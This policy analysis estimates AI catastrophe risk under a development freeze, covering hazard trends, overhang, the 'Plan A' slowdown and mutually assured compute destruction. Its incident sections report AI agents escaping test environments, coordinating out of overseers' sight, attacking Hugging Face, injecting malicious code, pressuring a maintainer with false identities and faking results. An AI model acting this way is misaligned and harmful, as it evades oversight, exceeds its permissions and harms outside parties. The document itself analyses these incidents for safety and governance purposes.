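If the hazard rate stays above some positive level forever, catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that permanent stagnation could doom a civilisation that would have survived by moving on to safer technology. They imagine the world returning to the conditions of 1924. The hazard might have been lower then, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in catastrophe.

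The argument is valid, but it can take a very long time to matter. At a constant 0.2% a year, the chance of catastrophe takes almost 350 years to reach 50%. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, where the hazard starts at 0.1% a year, a sudden jump equal to ten years of progress raises the chance of long-term survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, from 65%. In their simplest model, the hazard also depends only on the overall level of technology. But people could still develop vaccines and repair software during a freeze on AI, so the hazard from existing models could fall.

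Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a different case against waiting. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He reaches this result by considering the interests of people already alive, all of whom will eventually die if nothing changes. Most of the state risk in his comparison therefore comes from causes other than AI, and someone who cares equally about future generations would accept much less transition risk.

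### Why the trend matters more than the present level

Suppose existing AI systems now create a 0.2% chance per year of some catastrophe. This figure and the rates of change in the table are invented.

| Trend in the hazard rate | Hazard rate after 20 years | Risk within 10 years | Risk within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 20% a year | 7.7% a year | 5.5% | 34% |
| Stays constant | 0.2% a year | 2.0% | 3.9% |
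| Falls by 20% a year | 0.002% a year | 0.8% | 0.9% |

All three cases start with the same systems and the same hazard, but the risk over 20 years differs by a factor of almost 40. An error in the starting hazard changes the 20-year risk less. If the hazard today were 0.02% and grew by 20% a year, the 20-year risk would be 4%, about the same as for a constant hazard ten times as high. If it were 2% and fell by 20% a year, the risk would be 8.5%.

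Over short periods, the present level of risk matters more than the trend, so it should matter more to anyone planning for the next election rather than the next two decades. After three years, the risks in the table's three cases are 0.8%, 0.6% and 0.4%. The trend is also hard to observe when the risks are this small. The chance of getting through three years without a catastrophe is above 99% in every case, so doing so would provide almost no evidence about which case the world is in.

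The hazard would be unlikely to grow steadily for 20 years under a full freeze, because the number of copies that can run is limited and everyone who wants to use a model will eventually be using one. If the hazard grew by 20% a year for five years and then levelled off, the 20-year risk would be 8.7%.

### What moves the hazard up or down

The hazard can rise even while defences improve. Suppose the number of attempted attacks grows by 50% a year, while better defences cut each attempt's chance of success by 20% a year. The hazard is then multiplied by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 each year, which is the growing case in the table, and the 20-year risk is 34%. If the number of attempts stopped growing and defences kept improving at the same rate, the hazard would fall by 20% a year and the 20-year risk would be 0.9%.

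The number of attempts grows as capabilities reach open-weight models and as more people learn to use existing models. Better tools and further training raise the chance of success, sometimes quickly. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that, about a month after the original model's launch, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. A strict training freeze would have prevented that improvement.

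Defences reduce the risk from existing AI systems. When a company fixes a software flaw, attackers can no longer use it on any computer that installs the update. A model that never improves can find only a limited number of flaws in a program that never changes, so it should become less useful to attackers as owners fix them. But programmers keep writing new software with new flaws, and many owners are slow to update. Monitoring also helps, because people who notice an attack early can stop it before it does much damage.

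Defenders, like attackers, need good models. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could not use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and turned to Chinese models instead. The US government had made the American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. So a safeguard that makes misuse harder can also make an attack more likely to succeed. Nvidia later launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share defensive tools, although Platformer thinks it is mostly a lobbying effort.

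Past harms can also raise the hazard of later ones. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) argues that smaller harms could build up until they cross a critical threshold, whereas *Superintelligence* and most work after it focus on a single decisive disaster. For instance, years of AI-written propaganda might leave a country less able to respond to a serious cyberattack. The formula for P still works, but h then depends on earlier harms and can't be estimated from the models and chips alone.

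### Harms that depend on numbers and harms that depend on capability

Fraud grows with the number of people and AI copies involved. Because it already happens every day, the expected number of cases or the money lost is a better measure than the probability of at least one case. If half the fraudsters lost access to AI, AI-assisted fraud would fall by roughly half. A shrinking stock of chips would reduce it much later, because writing a convincing message takes very little computing power and fraudsters can outbid many other users for it.

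The risk of losing control of AI depends mainly on how capable the most capable system is and how much freedom people give it. If a model can evade its operators' control, a single copy might be enough to cause a loss of control. If it can't, extra copies add little danger unless they can do together what one copy cannot.

Most other harms fall between these two.

| Harm | What the hazard depends on | What would happen under a full freeze |
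|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Number of users and copies | Continues, and may grow until adoption levels off |
| Cyberattack | Number of attackers, and their models' ability relative to the defences | Continues, but declines if owners repair flaws faster than attackers find ways to use them |
| Biological attack | Whether an available model can help with the hardest steps, then how many people try | Stays low unless existing models can already give that help |
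| Loss of control | The most capable system and the freedom it has | No risk if no existing system is capable enough; otherwise the risk remains while anyone runs one |

Open-weight models matter most for misuse, while the strongest models, which are held inside a few companies and in some cases have never been used by the public, probably matter most for loss of control. A developer or a government could also switch off these company-held models most easily. A large number of downloaded models is therefore better evidence that some future misuse is already unavoidable than that a loss of control is.

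### How much AI helped novices in a biology laboratory

Only one large trial has measured how much AI helps beginners with the practical work of making a virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, all of them had a laboratory and ordinary internet access, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

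Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial found no sign of a benefit on its main measure. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69%, compared with 55%), but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also got further through the work, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

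The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the people without AI and 40% of those with it to finish the central tasks. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The tasks were also easier than a real project, since nobody had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the steps into one continuous process. Other features of the trial may have hidden some of AI's benefit. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, 40% of those with AI never gave it a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

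Taken at face value, the pooled estimate implies that AI raises the third factor in the hazard, the chance that an attempt succeeds, by about 40%. How much this matters depends on the risk without AI. If the hazard from untrained attackers were 0.01% a year (an invented figure), even an increase at the top of the interval would raise the 20-year risk only from 0.2% to 0.5%. This assumes that the same number of people try, but people with AI were more likely to start the tasks in the trial, so attempts could also become more common.

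Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and models have improved a great deal since the trial. Open-weight models have probably reached the level of the mid-2025 models by now, judging by how soon they usually catch up with closed ones. The trial is therefore most informative about help from open-weight models that are already released and that nobody can withdraw, and it suggests that this help was modest for beginners. It is much less informative about the best models of late 2026, or about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next.

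### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 puzzles in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program to find hidden text. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents took part directly in the attack over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board while trying to work out how to get past the test.

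The attack shows that loss of control does not depend only on the ability of a single copy. The 700 agents could share what they had found, so together they may have managed what one could not. But they had similar instructions and read the same messages, so for estimating a hazard rate, the attack is closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* notes that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran an internal model that OpenAI had not released. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack is therefore evidence about what existing systems can do, but mostly not about systems that the public could use. Part of the hazard also came from developing and testing new models. A full freeze would leave no new models to test, so this source of danger would shrink even if OpenAI kept the weights.

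The main independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), has its own limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises for it. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points to matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed.

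METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These incidents suggest that the July attack was not a freak event. They can't be used to calculate a hazard rate, because nobody knows how many times agents ran without incident or how many incidents went unnoticed.

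### AISI's tests with live internet access

AISI had its own incident later that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. They took none in the other 112. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person in charge, who refused to approve it.

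| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About one in five of the Mythos 5 runs therefore involved at least one such action. The other five models had no cases in 44 runs, but this is only limited reassurance. Even if they misbehaved in nearly 7% of runs on average, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no cases. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

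The conditions also made such behaviour more likely than in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and missing classifiers.

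AISI found no resulting real-world harm and no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. It said it could not yet tell how likely the behaviour would be elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their targets were real. The one-in-five figure is therefore an estimate for one model in one permissive set-up, and multiplying it by the number of agents in use worldwide would produce a meaningless total.

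The tests are more useful as evidence about defences. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, through general security monitoring rather than a system that watched the tests as they ran. It then stopped every run within an hour. A human reviewer helped prevent worse outcomes, as did a member of the public who opened a suspicious file in an isolated environment. AISI says worse outcomes were only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on people's vigilance. Similar precautions might fail against a more capable agent, but no such agent would be developed under a full freeze. AISI is also already adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

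A second testing organisation reported similar cases on the same day as AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### Disagreement over what the incidents mean

Some experts think the attack on Hugging Face reveals more about OpenAI than about AI. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that very basic engineering practices could have prevented the attack. In her view, talk of autonomous machines lets the company avoid responsibility while making its products seem powerful. Newport adds in *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue* that these systems were built to get around network restrictions and break into servers. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Haggstrom's *Going rogue*, likewise blames the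 people who designed the test and relaxed some of the usual security controls.

If the hazard comes largely from careless operators, it should fall as companies learn to run their tests properly. But an agent that does what its designers trained it to do can still attack the wrong target, and the companies, criminals and hobbyists who run capable agents in future will not all be careful.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This and Khlaaf's argument that basic precautions would have prevented the July attack can both be true, because she is discussing the agents OpenAI had in July and the researchers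 are discussing future ones. Her argument is more relevant to the risk that would remain under a full freeze, because agents would stay roughly as capable as they are while operators could continue to improve their security.

Stuart Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. In *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels presents him as believing that AI has now crossed the threshold beyond which people no longer have a say in what happens. Russell's quoted claim is more limited. He describes an earlier point, when less time remains before AI becomes capable enough to escape control than people need to work out how to control it. He says most of the people he talks to think the world has already passed that point.

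The earlier point Russell describes depends on how long AI will take to reach the dangerous level and how long the control problem will take to solve, and neither is a property of today's models. If AI will take five more years and the control problem will take ten, the world has passed the point. If developers slowed down so that the dangerous level was 15 years away, and control research continued at its old pace, the world would be back on the safe side of it. So his acquaintances could be right about the present course even if existing models haven't settled the outcome.

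## Whether a halt stores up risk for the day it ends

Any of the three freezes could end if a new government repealed it, a country left the treaty behind it, or it expired. What people could then do with AI would depend on what they had accumulated during the freeze. A halt could therefore keep risk low for ten years and still leave more committed risk at its end than at its start.

This problem is usually called overhang. *Cruxes for overhang*, a post from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines it as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and had permission.

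Suppose a freeze stops anyone from training large new models for five years, while companies keep buying chips and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. If the stock of chips grows 2.6 times a year and training efficiency triples every year, the stock ends up about 120 times as large and efficiency 243 times as high. When the freeze ends, a developer that devotes the same share of the world's chips to a training run as before can use about 120 times as much computation and much better algorithms. If each tenfold increase adds 15 points on Epoch's index, the chips add about 31 points and the algorithms about 36. If all of this worked, a single training run lasting a few months would deliver about five years of progress.

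What builds up depends on what the halt covers.

| What stops | What builds up unused | What happens when the halt ends |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chips and better algorithms | Developers can use both in their next training run |
| New chips | Very little, because developers use better algorithms as they appear | Capacity grows only as fast as factories deliver chips |
| Use of better algorithms, while chips keep arriving | Chips, and any methods that researchers have found but may not use | Developers can apply the methods to all the chips at once |
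| Chips, training and research | Almost nothing | Progress restarts from the old level |

A chip freeze therefore stores up much less risk than a training freeze, provided that manufacturers don't stockpile chips. Developers can use an overhang in algorithms faster than any other kind, since published methods are free to copy. But those methods are of little use without the chips to run them.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses an older definition of overhang, which concerns running AI systems rather than training them. Under this definition, the world already has enough hardware to run many powerful systems by the time someone develops the software, so a large number of copies soon follow the first system. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on about 8. If so, the training cluster alone could have run about 1,250 copies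 as soon as training ended.

### Whether progress catches up

AI Impacts compares two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, developers quickly catch up to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, they continue at the old rate from where they stopped, so a five-year pause leaves them permanently five years behind. AI Impacts expects the truth to lie somewhere in between but does not know where.

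The risk depends partly on whether developers can make good use of a sudden increase in computation. AI Impacts thinks a training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better for a developer that had completed one of 10²⁷ operations a year earlier. A pause also interrupts the feedback that normally speeds up progress, in which better models bring in revenue for larger runs, help with research, and attract staff and investors. These effects make full catch-up less likely, but partial catch-up could still be abrupt. Using only half of the overhang in the five-year example would add more than 30 points within months.

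Overhang also matters only if people can evade the restraint or it ends suddenly. A limit on training might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might drop it for fear that a rival was pulling ahead. AI Impacts suggests planning from the start for how the limit will end, for example by raising it gradually or replacing it with safety audits of each training run.

The answer still depends on how much worse it is to get two years of progress all at once after a two-year halt than to get it steadily. AI Impacts thinks that time is most valuable to safety researchers when they can study models close to the dangerous level. A jump would skip much of that period. It would also give governments and the public less chance to adapt to weaker systems before facing stronger ones.

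### What happened with other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a case in which something external halted a technology while its most important input kept improving, and progress then caught up. It found no good example.

The closest case was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car broke it. During the Second World War, industry had turned to other things, but engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. After the 1963 record, speeds rose very quickly for two years, then progress stopped again just short of the pre-war trend. Few people had put much money into the record, so someone might have fitted a jet engine to a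 car sooner if the record had mattered more.

Optical cables fit the expected pattern better, with steady growth, a pause, and a rapid return to the trend. But the pause came from the technology itself, because the next generation of cables needed three changes at once. Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, was at least an external halt that ended completely. Americans drank less after it than before, which does not suggest that production costs fell suddenly, although the researcher could not find cost data.

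Readers discussing *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* on an online forum proposed warships as an example. Treaties limited battleship construction between the world wars, and the United States then built an enormous fleet, including many aircraft carriers. The researcher found figures that seemed to show overhang for the American navy and possibly the Italian one, but for no other great power. A naval history blogger then convinced him that the figures were unreliable. The United States would also have built many ships during World War II without the earlier treaties.

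AI Impacts offers several reasons why overhang might be rare. Governments usually extend temporary bans or replace them with other rules. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily banned all recombinant DNA experiments, and strict guidelines followed. A ban also drives away investors and staff, and staff take longer to return. And if the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for its main input, that input improves more slowly too.

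The search is weaker evidence than its several hundred graphs might suggest, because few of them show an outside force stopping progress while the input kept improving, and only those test the idea. AI may also be unusual. A reader of AI Impacts argued that most technologies are held back by research into the technology itself, whereas the bottleneck for AI might be computing, which will keep getting cheaper with or without a pause. The search is a good reason not to assume that full catch-up would follow a halt, but it can't rule out a large partial catch-up.

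### Whether companies would keep buying chips

The five-year example assumed that the stock of chips would grow as usual during the freeze. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* disputes this. AI progress depends on chips, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, including tools for large training runs and teams of very talented people working on the same problem. If large training runs stopped, demand for nearly all of these would fall. Many improvements also have to happen in sequence, so developers could not make up for lost years just by spending more afterwards.

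A training freeze would remove only a small part of current chip use, because final training runs used only a small share of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 and companies would still need chips to serve existing models. But companies order chips years ahead partly because they expect to have better models to sell, and without that expectation they would probably order far fewer. If the stock of chips grew by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 2.6, it would be about 8 times as large after five years instead of 120 times, and the chips would be worth 13 points instead of 31.

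None of this helps if governments deliberately keep building chips during the halt, which is what the most detailed recent plan recommends.

### Why Plan A limits software and builds chips

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI Futures Model, published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A* as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, developers would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments intervene and delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a deal between all the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. The plan is slow only compared with what might otherwise happen. According to Rodriguez and Cox, economic growth in the plan still roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s.

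The deal is meant to prevent a software-driven intelligence explosion, the self-accelerating progress discussed earlier. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a pause in software progress from about 2030, just before such an explosion would begin, while countries keep adding chips. Companies may still research new algorithms but must publish them, and a group of countries called the Consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the countries also share control over the supply of new chips and put all new and existing chips in data centres that both sides can audit.

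The plan calls for more chips because safer methods are often less efficient. Many current models reason in ordinary language before they answer, and people can read this reasoning to look for signs of bad intentions. A model might do more with less computation if it reasoned in numbers that nobody can read, often called neuralese. If neuralese cut the computation needed for some capability by a factor of ten, to use an invented figure, developers with ten times as many chips could reach that capability without it. The plan calls the extra computation that safer methods need a safety tax, and developers can cover a larger one when chips are plentiful.

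Chips are also easier to control than ideas, because a secret project can copy a published algorithm but not a data centre. If legitimate developers improve their models mainly by adding chips, they give less help to anyone working outside the deal. More capable models could also do much of the safety research, which the authors consider more important than the length of the slowdown.

### How much faster a breakdown would be

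Forethought, a research organisation, compares the extra chips to dry tinder. If the deal collapses, someone can start the explosion that it was meant to prevent, with far more computing power than in 2030. The calculation uses two figures from the AI Futures Project: how quickly the stock of chips grows under the plan, and an estimate that each tenfold increase in computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the stock has grown by a factor of K, then

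speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ K)

which is roughly K^0.7. Under Plan A, the stock grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year from 2030 until the end of 2033, or about fivefold annually. From 2034 to 2040 it grows by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. Forethought uses the midpoint of 0.2 and rounds the growth by the start of 2033 from 126-fold to 100-fold. Two tenfold increases give a speed-up of 5 × 5 = 25. By 2040 there have been four, which gives 5⁴ = 625, or about 600.

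The next table repeats the calculation without rounding the growth to whole factors of ten. It assumes that the explosion would have taken one year with the chips of 2030. The last column also assumes that 5% of the work takes the same amount of time however many chips are available.

| Breakdown at the start of | Growth in chips since 2030 | Speed-up | Duration | Duration if 5% of the work can't be sped up |
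|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 5 times | 3 | 118 days | 130 days |
| 2033 | 126 times | 29 | 12 days | 30 days |
| 2034 | 630 times | 91 | 4 days | 22 days |
| 2037 | 2,500 times | 240 | 1.5 days | 20 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 | 14 hours | 19 days |

The result for 2040 is much less certain than the one for 2033. If the stock grew by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year after 2033 instead of 0.2, the speed-up in 2040 would be about 240-fold, and at 0.3 it would be about 1,600-fold. Varying the fivefold figure has an even larger effect. In the simulations described earlier, a tenfold cut in computing slowed progress by a factor of 3.5 to 8. If a tenfold increase sped up progress by the same factor, the speed-up would be 12 to 64-fold after two tenfold increases and 150 to about 4,100-fold after four.

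The fivefold figure is also unlikely to hold over four successive tenfold increases. Some experiments take a set time to run, and researchers can't plan the next one until they have seen the result. The last column shows that even a small amount of such work limits the speed. The explosion would still take a few weeks instead of a year, but it would make little difference whether the deal collapsed in 2034 or 2040.

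The calculation also uses the world's total stock, while a country that broke the deal might have only its own chips. Forethought reports that under Plan A, the United States' share of the world's computing power would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. American computing power would therefore grow about 4,400-fold and Chinese computing power 25,000-fold. By the same formula, an explosion would be about 350 times faster in the United States and 1,200 times faster in China than one using only that country's 2030 chips.

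More chips would also let more companies and countries start an explosion. A country that feared another was about to start one would have a reason to go first, so the extra chips could make the deal more likely to collapse and a collapse more dangerous. Forbidden algorithms add to the problem because anyone who broke the deal could start using all of them immediately. The table leaves out these algorithms, which could make progress in the first weeks faster than it shows.

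How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would have been without the deal. Forethought points out that if an explosion were 99% likely to cause human extinction anyway, making it 100 times faster could hardly add to the risk. But without the deal, a shortage of chips might have prevented any explosion, leaving the risk of extinction at only about 10%. In that case, Plan A's chips could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

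### Mutually assured compute destruction

To deal with this problem, the plan proposes mutually assured compute destruction (MACD). The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and China would put its own in Canada. American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted "continue" messages, and Chinese chips would depend on the United States in the same way. If one country detected that the other had broken the deal, it would stop the messages and destroy the other's data centres. The sites are near the rival so that the owner would struggle to defend them. The owner could still wreck its own data centres before it left, so that the rival could not seize them.

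Each country also keeps an agreed reserve of chips in what the plan calls cold storage, out of the other's reach. The reserves follow the balance of power before the deal: 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. If both sides carried out MACD, the world would return to roughly its 2030 stock, and an explosion would again take about a year by Forethought's formula. It might be faster, because destroying data centres does not destroy the algorithms discovered during the deal.

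Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a related idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter one another's bids for dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any such project. MACD goes further, because each country agrees in advance to make its data centres easy to destroy.

Forethought gives three reasons to doubt that MACD would work. First, if an intelligence explosion takes only days, a country that needs several days to confirm a violation may find out too late. Second, the country would have to destroy its rival's data centres just as quickly, before the rival could send troops to defend them. Third, MACD gets harder when more than two countries have enough chips. If European data centres were divided between sites near the United States and sites near China, for example, neither country could destroy them all alone, so each would have to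 trust its rival to destroy the rest.

Forethought's greatest doubt about MACD is whether a government would actually destroy a cheater's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation if it attacks. Under MACD, the same expectation could stop a government from acting against a cheater. If China destroyed American data centres, it would lose its own and enter any race that followed with a tenth of American computing power instead of about half. The cheater might also have already copied its improved models elsewhere. A president who was not convinced that a fast intelligence explosion would be catastrophic might therefore prefer to join the race.

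Destroying data centres is not enough if the factories that make chips survive, because a country could rebuild quickly, and by the late 2030s robots could rebuild the factories. Plan A therefore makes the factories and robots easy to destroy too, and by then they would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia has successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against destroying most of the economy. It suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without human approval. Human hesitation could not then stop the destruction, but a false alarm could destroy most of what both countries had built.

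*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear signal. Both sides know that radar stations can detect missiles, but to identify dangerous progress in AI, governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree. The plan also has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction, so governments might be reluctant to sign it. A country that depended less on AI than its rival might trigger MACD to gain an economic advantage. One of the plan's authors replied that open research combined with MACD would still be a significant improvement on the present situation, and that he would welcome a better procedure.

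Under Article XV of a draft treaty, a country that withdraws must move its large clusters of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment to places approved by the treaty's international agency, or make them permanently unusable. Other members may still take action against it if they find credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence. These terms would prevent a country from leaving with everything it had built under the treaty's protection, but other members would have to enforce them when the departing country has the most reason to resist.

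### Limiting chips and letting software advance

Forethought leans towards the opposite plan, in which governments would ban new chips and chip factories while developers slowly improved their models through better software. If this deal collapsed, nobody would have a huge new stock of chips with which to start a fast explosion. The earlier estimates for a chip freeze suggest that models could still improve a great deal, so the plan would also need some control over the pace of software progress.

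*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* gives some support to this. In the model, capability depends on investment, chip efficiency and software efficiency, and an explosion begins when their combined effect reaches a fixed level. Developers who reach that level mainly by spending more have more software improvements left to use and more chips to run AI researchers on. In one comparison, making spending rise three times as fast before the explosion roughly doubles the top speed of progress during it. The author chose several of the inputs arbitrarily and says the model may be wrong in important ways, so the result is mainly useful for showing that limiting one input can leave more of another to use later.

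Forethought acknowledges two main drawbacks to limiting chips. Developers would have to rely sooner on efficient but less readable methods such as neuralese, because they could sacrifice less efficiency for safety. Better software would also spread more easily to secret projects. To limit that spread, Forethought suggests tightening security, favoring algorithms that work well only on very large numbers of chips, and designing software and chips together so that the software runs badly on other hardware.

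Forethought is not sure which plan is safer, but argues for starting with software because that makes it easier to change course. If neuralese proves too dangerous, countries can build more chips, although this will take time. If they build the chips first and then discover that MACD does not work, they will have to destroy valuable data centres and factories, which they will be very reluctant to do. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement made a similar proposal, which would let algorithms improve but heavily restrict the supply of chips. The commenter thinks this could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

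### How likely a breakdown is and what it would cost

One of the plan's authors puts the chance that an international slowdown would collapse or degrade significantly in its first ten years at about 50%. If the risk were the same every year, it would be almost 7% a year, which gives a 19% chance of failure in the first three years and a further 31% over the next seven. So if a deal that began in 2030 failed within ten years, it would probably fail after the start of 2033, when the stock had already grown more than a hundredfold. The 50% includes deals that only degrade, which might not lead to a race, so it is too high as an estimate of complete collapse.

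Whether it makes sense to build chips during the halt then depends on a comparison. Let q be the chance that the deal fails and m the chance that countries carry out MACD when it does. Assume for simplicity that MACD cancels out the extra danger completely. Building chips reduces overall risk if

(1 − q) × benefit if the deal holds > q × (1 − m) × harm if it fails

As an invented example, suppose that if the deal held, the extra chips would lower the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 5% by providing the computing power for safer methods. If the deal failed and nobody carried out MACD, they would raise the risk from 20% to 60%. With q at 50%, the chips reduce risk only if m is above 75%. A pessimist might think that if the deal failed, the risk would be 90% without the extra chips and 95% with them. The harm is then only 5 percentage points, and building the chips reduces risk even if nobody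 carries out MACD. This helps explain why people who mostly accept the same estimates can disagree about Plan A.

If the extra chips also make the deal more likely to fail, as Forethought fears, they raise q, and the formula overstates the case for building them.

By the start of 2033, more than 99% of the chips in Plan A would have arrived since 2030. If the deal then collapsed and nobody carried out MACD, the chips from before the halt could alone produce an explosion that took about a year. The chips installed during the halt would shorten it to a few weeks at most. If the older chips were too few to produce an explosion, all of that danger would come from the newer ones. Chips installed during a halt can therefore commit the world to more risk than those installed before it, even if nobody misuses them while the halt lasts.

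## Which additions governance can still affect

If growth continues, most of the AI chips that will be running in two years have yet to leave a factory, and developers have yet to train most of the models that will run on them. Governments and companies can still prevent or delay these additions. How much risk they avoid by doing so depends on what would have happened otherwise:

marginal risk = risk with the action − risk under the baseline

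The baseline is what would happen without the action, and people choose it differently. Suppose a developer publishes a model that helps with cyberattacks, and the hazard rate of a catastrophic attack is then 0.6% a year (all figures in the table are invented).

| Baseline | Hazard under the baseline | What the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 0.1% a year | 0.5 percentage points |
| Only the models already available | 0.5% a year | 0.1 percentage points |
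| A rival publishes an equivalent model next month | 0.5% for a month, then 0.6% | 0.1 percentage points for a month, then nothing |

The model is equally dangerous in all three rows. A critic of the release will tend to compare it with a world without AI, while the developer will tend to compare it with models that rivals have released or soon will. When Anthropic argued in June that other models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, it was comparing Fable 5 with models already available.

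A full freeze can serve as a baseline too, and the marginal risk is then that of everything people have yet to build.

### Who can stop each inflow

| Addition | Who can stop it | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | A few chip designers and manufacturers, and the governments they answer to | Smuggled or weaker chips |
| Data centres | Local and national governments, and grid operators | Sites elsewhere, or sites with their own power |
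| Large training runs | The developer, or a government that can inspect its data centres | A competitor's training run |
| Open-weight releases | The developer, until it uploads the weights | Another open model, often within a year |
| Published algorithms | The researchers or their employer, until they publish | The same idea from someone else |

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can refuse to supply them. Inspectors can detect a large cluster by its size and power use, and regulators can measure computing power. A few companies dominate several steps of chip production. Data, algorithms and trained models, by contrast, are easy to share, and one person's use of them does not prevent anyone else's. But Sastry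 and colleagues warn that better algorithms and hardware could weaken controls on chips, and that some small, specialised models that need few chips could still be dangerous.

Algorithms are the hardest addition to hold back. A company can keep its own methods secret, but competitors may discover them independently, and none of the pauses in 2026 stopped other researchers from publishing.

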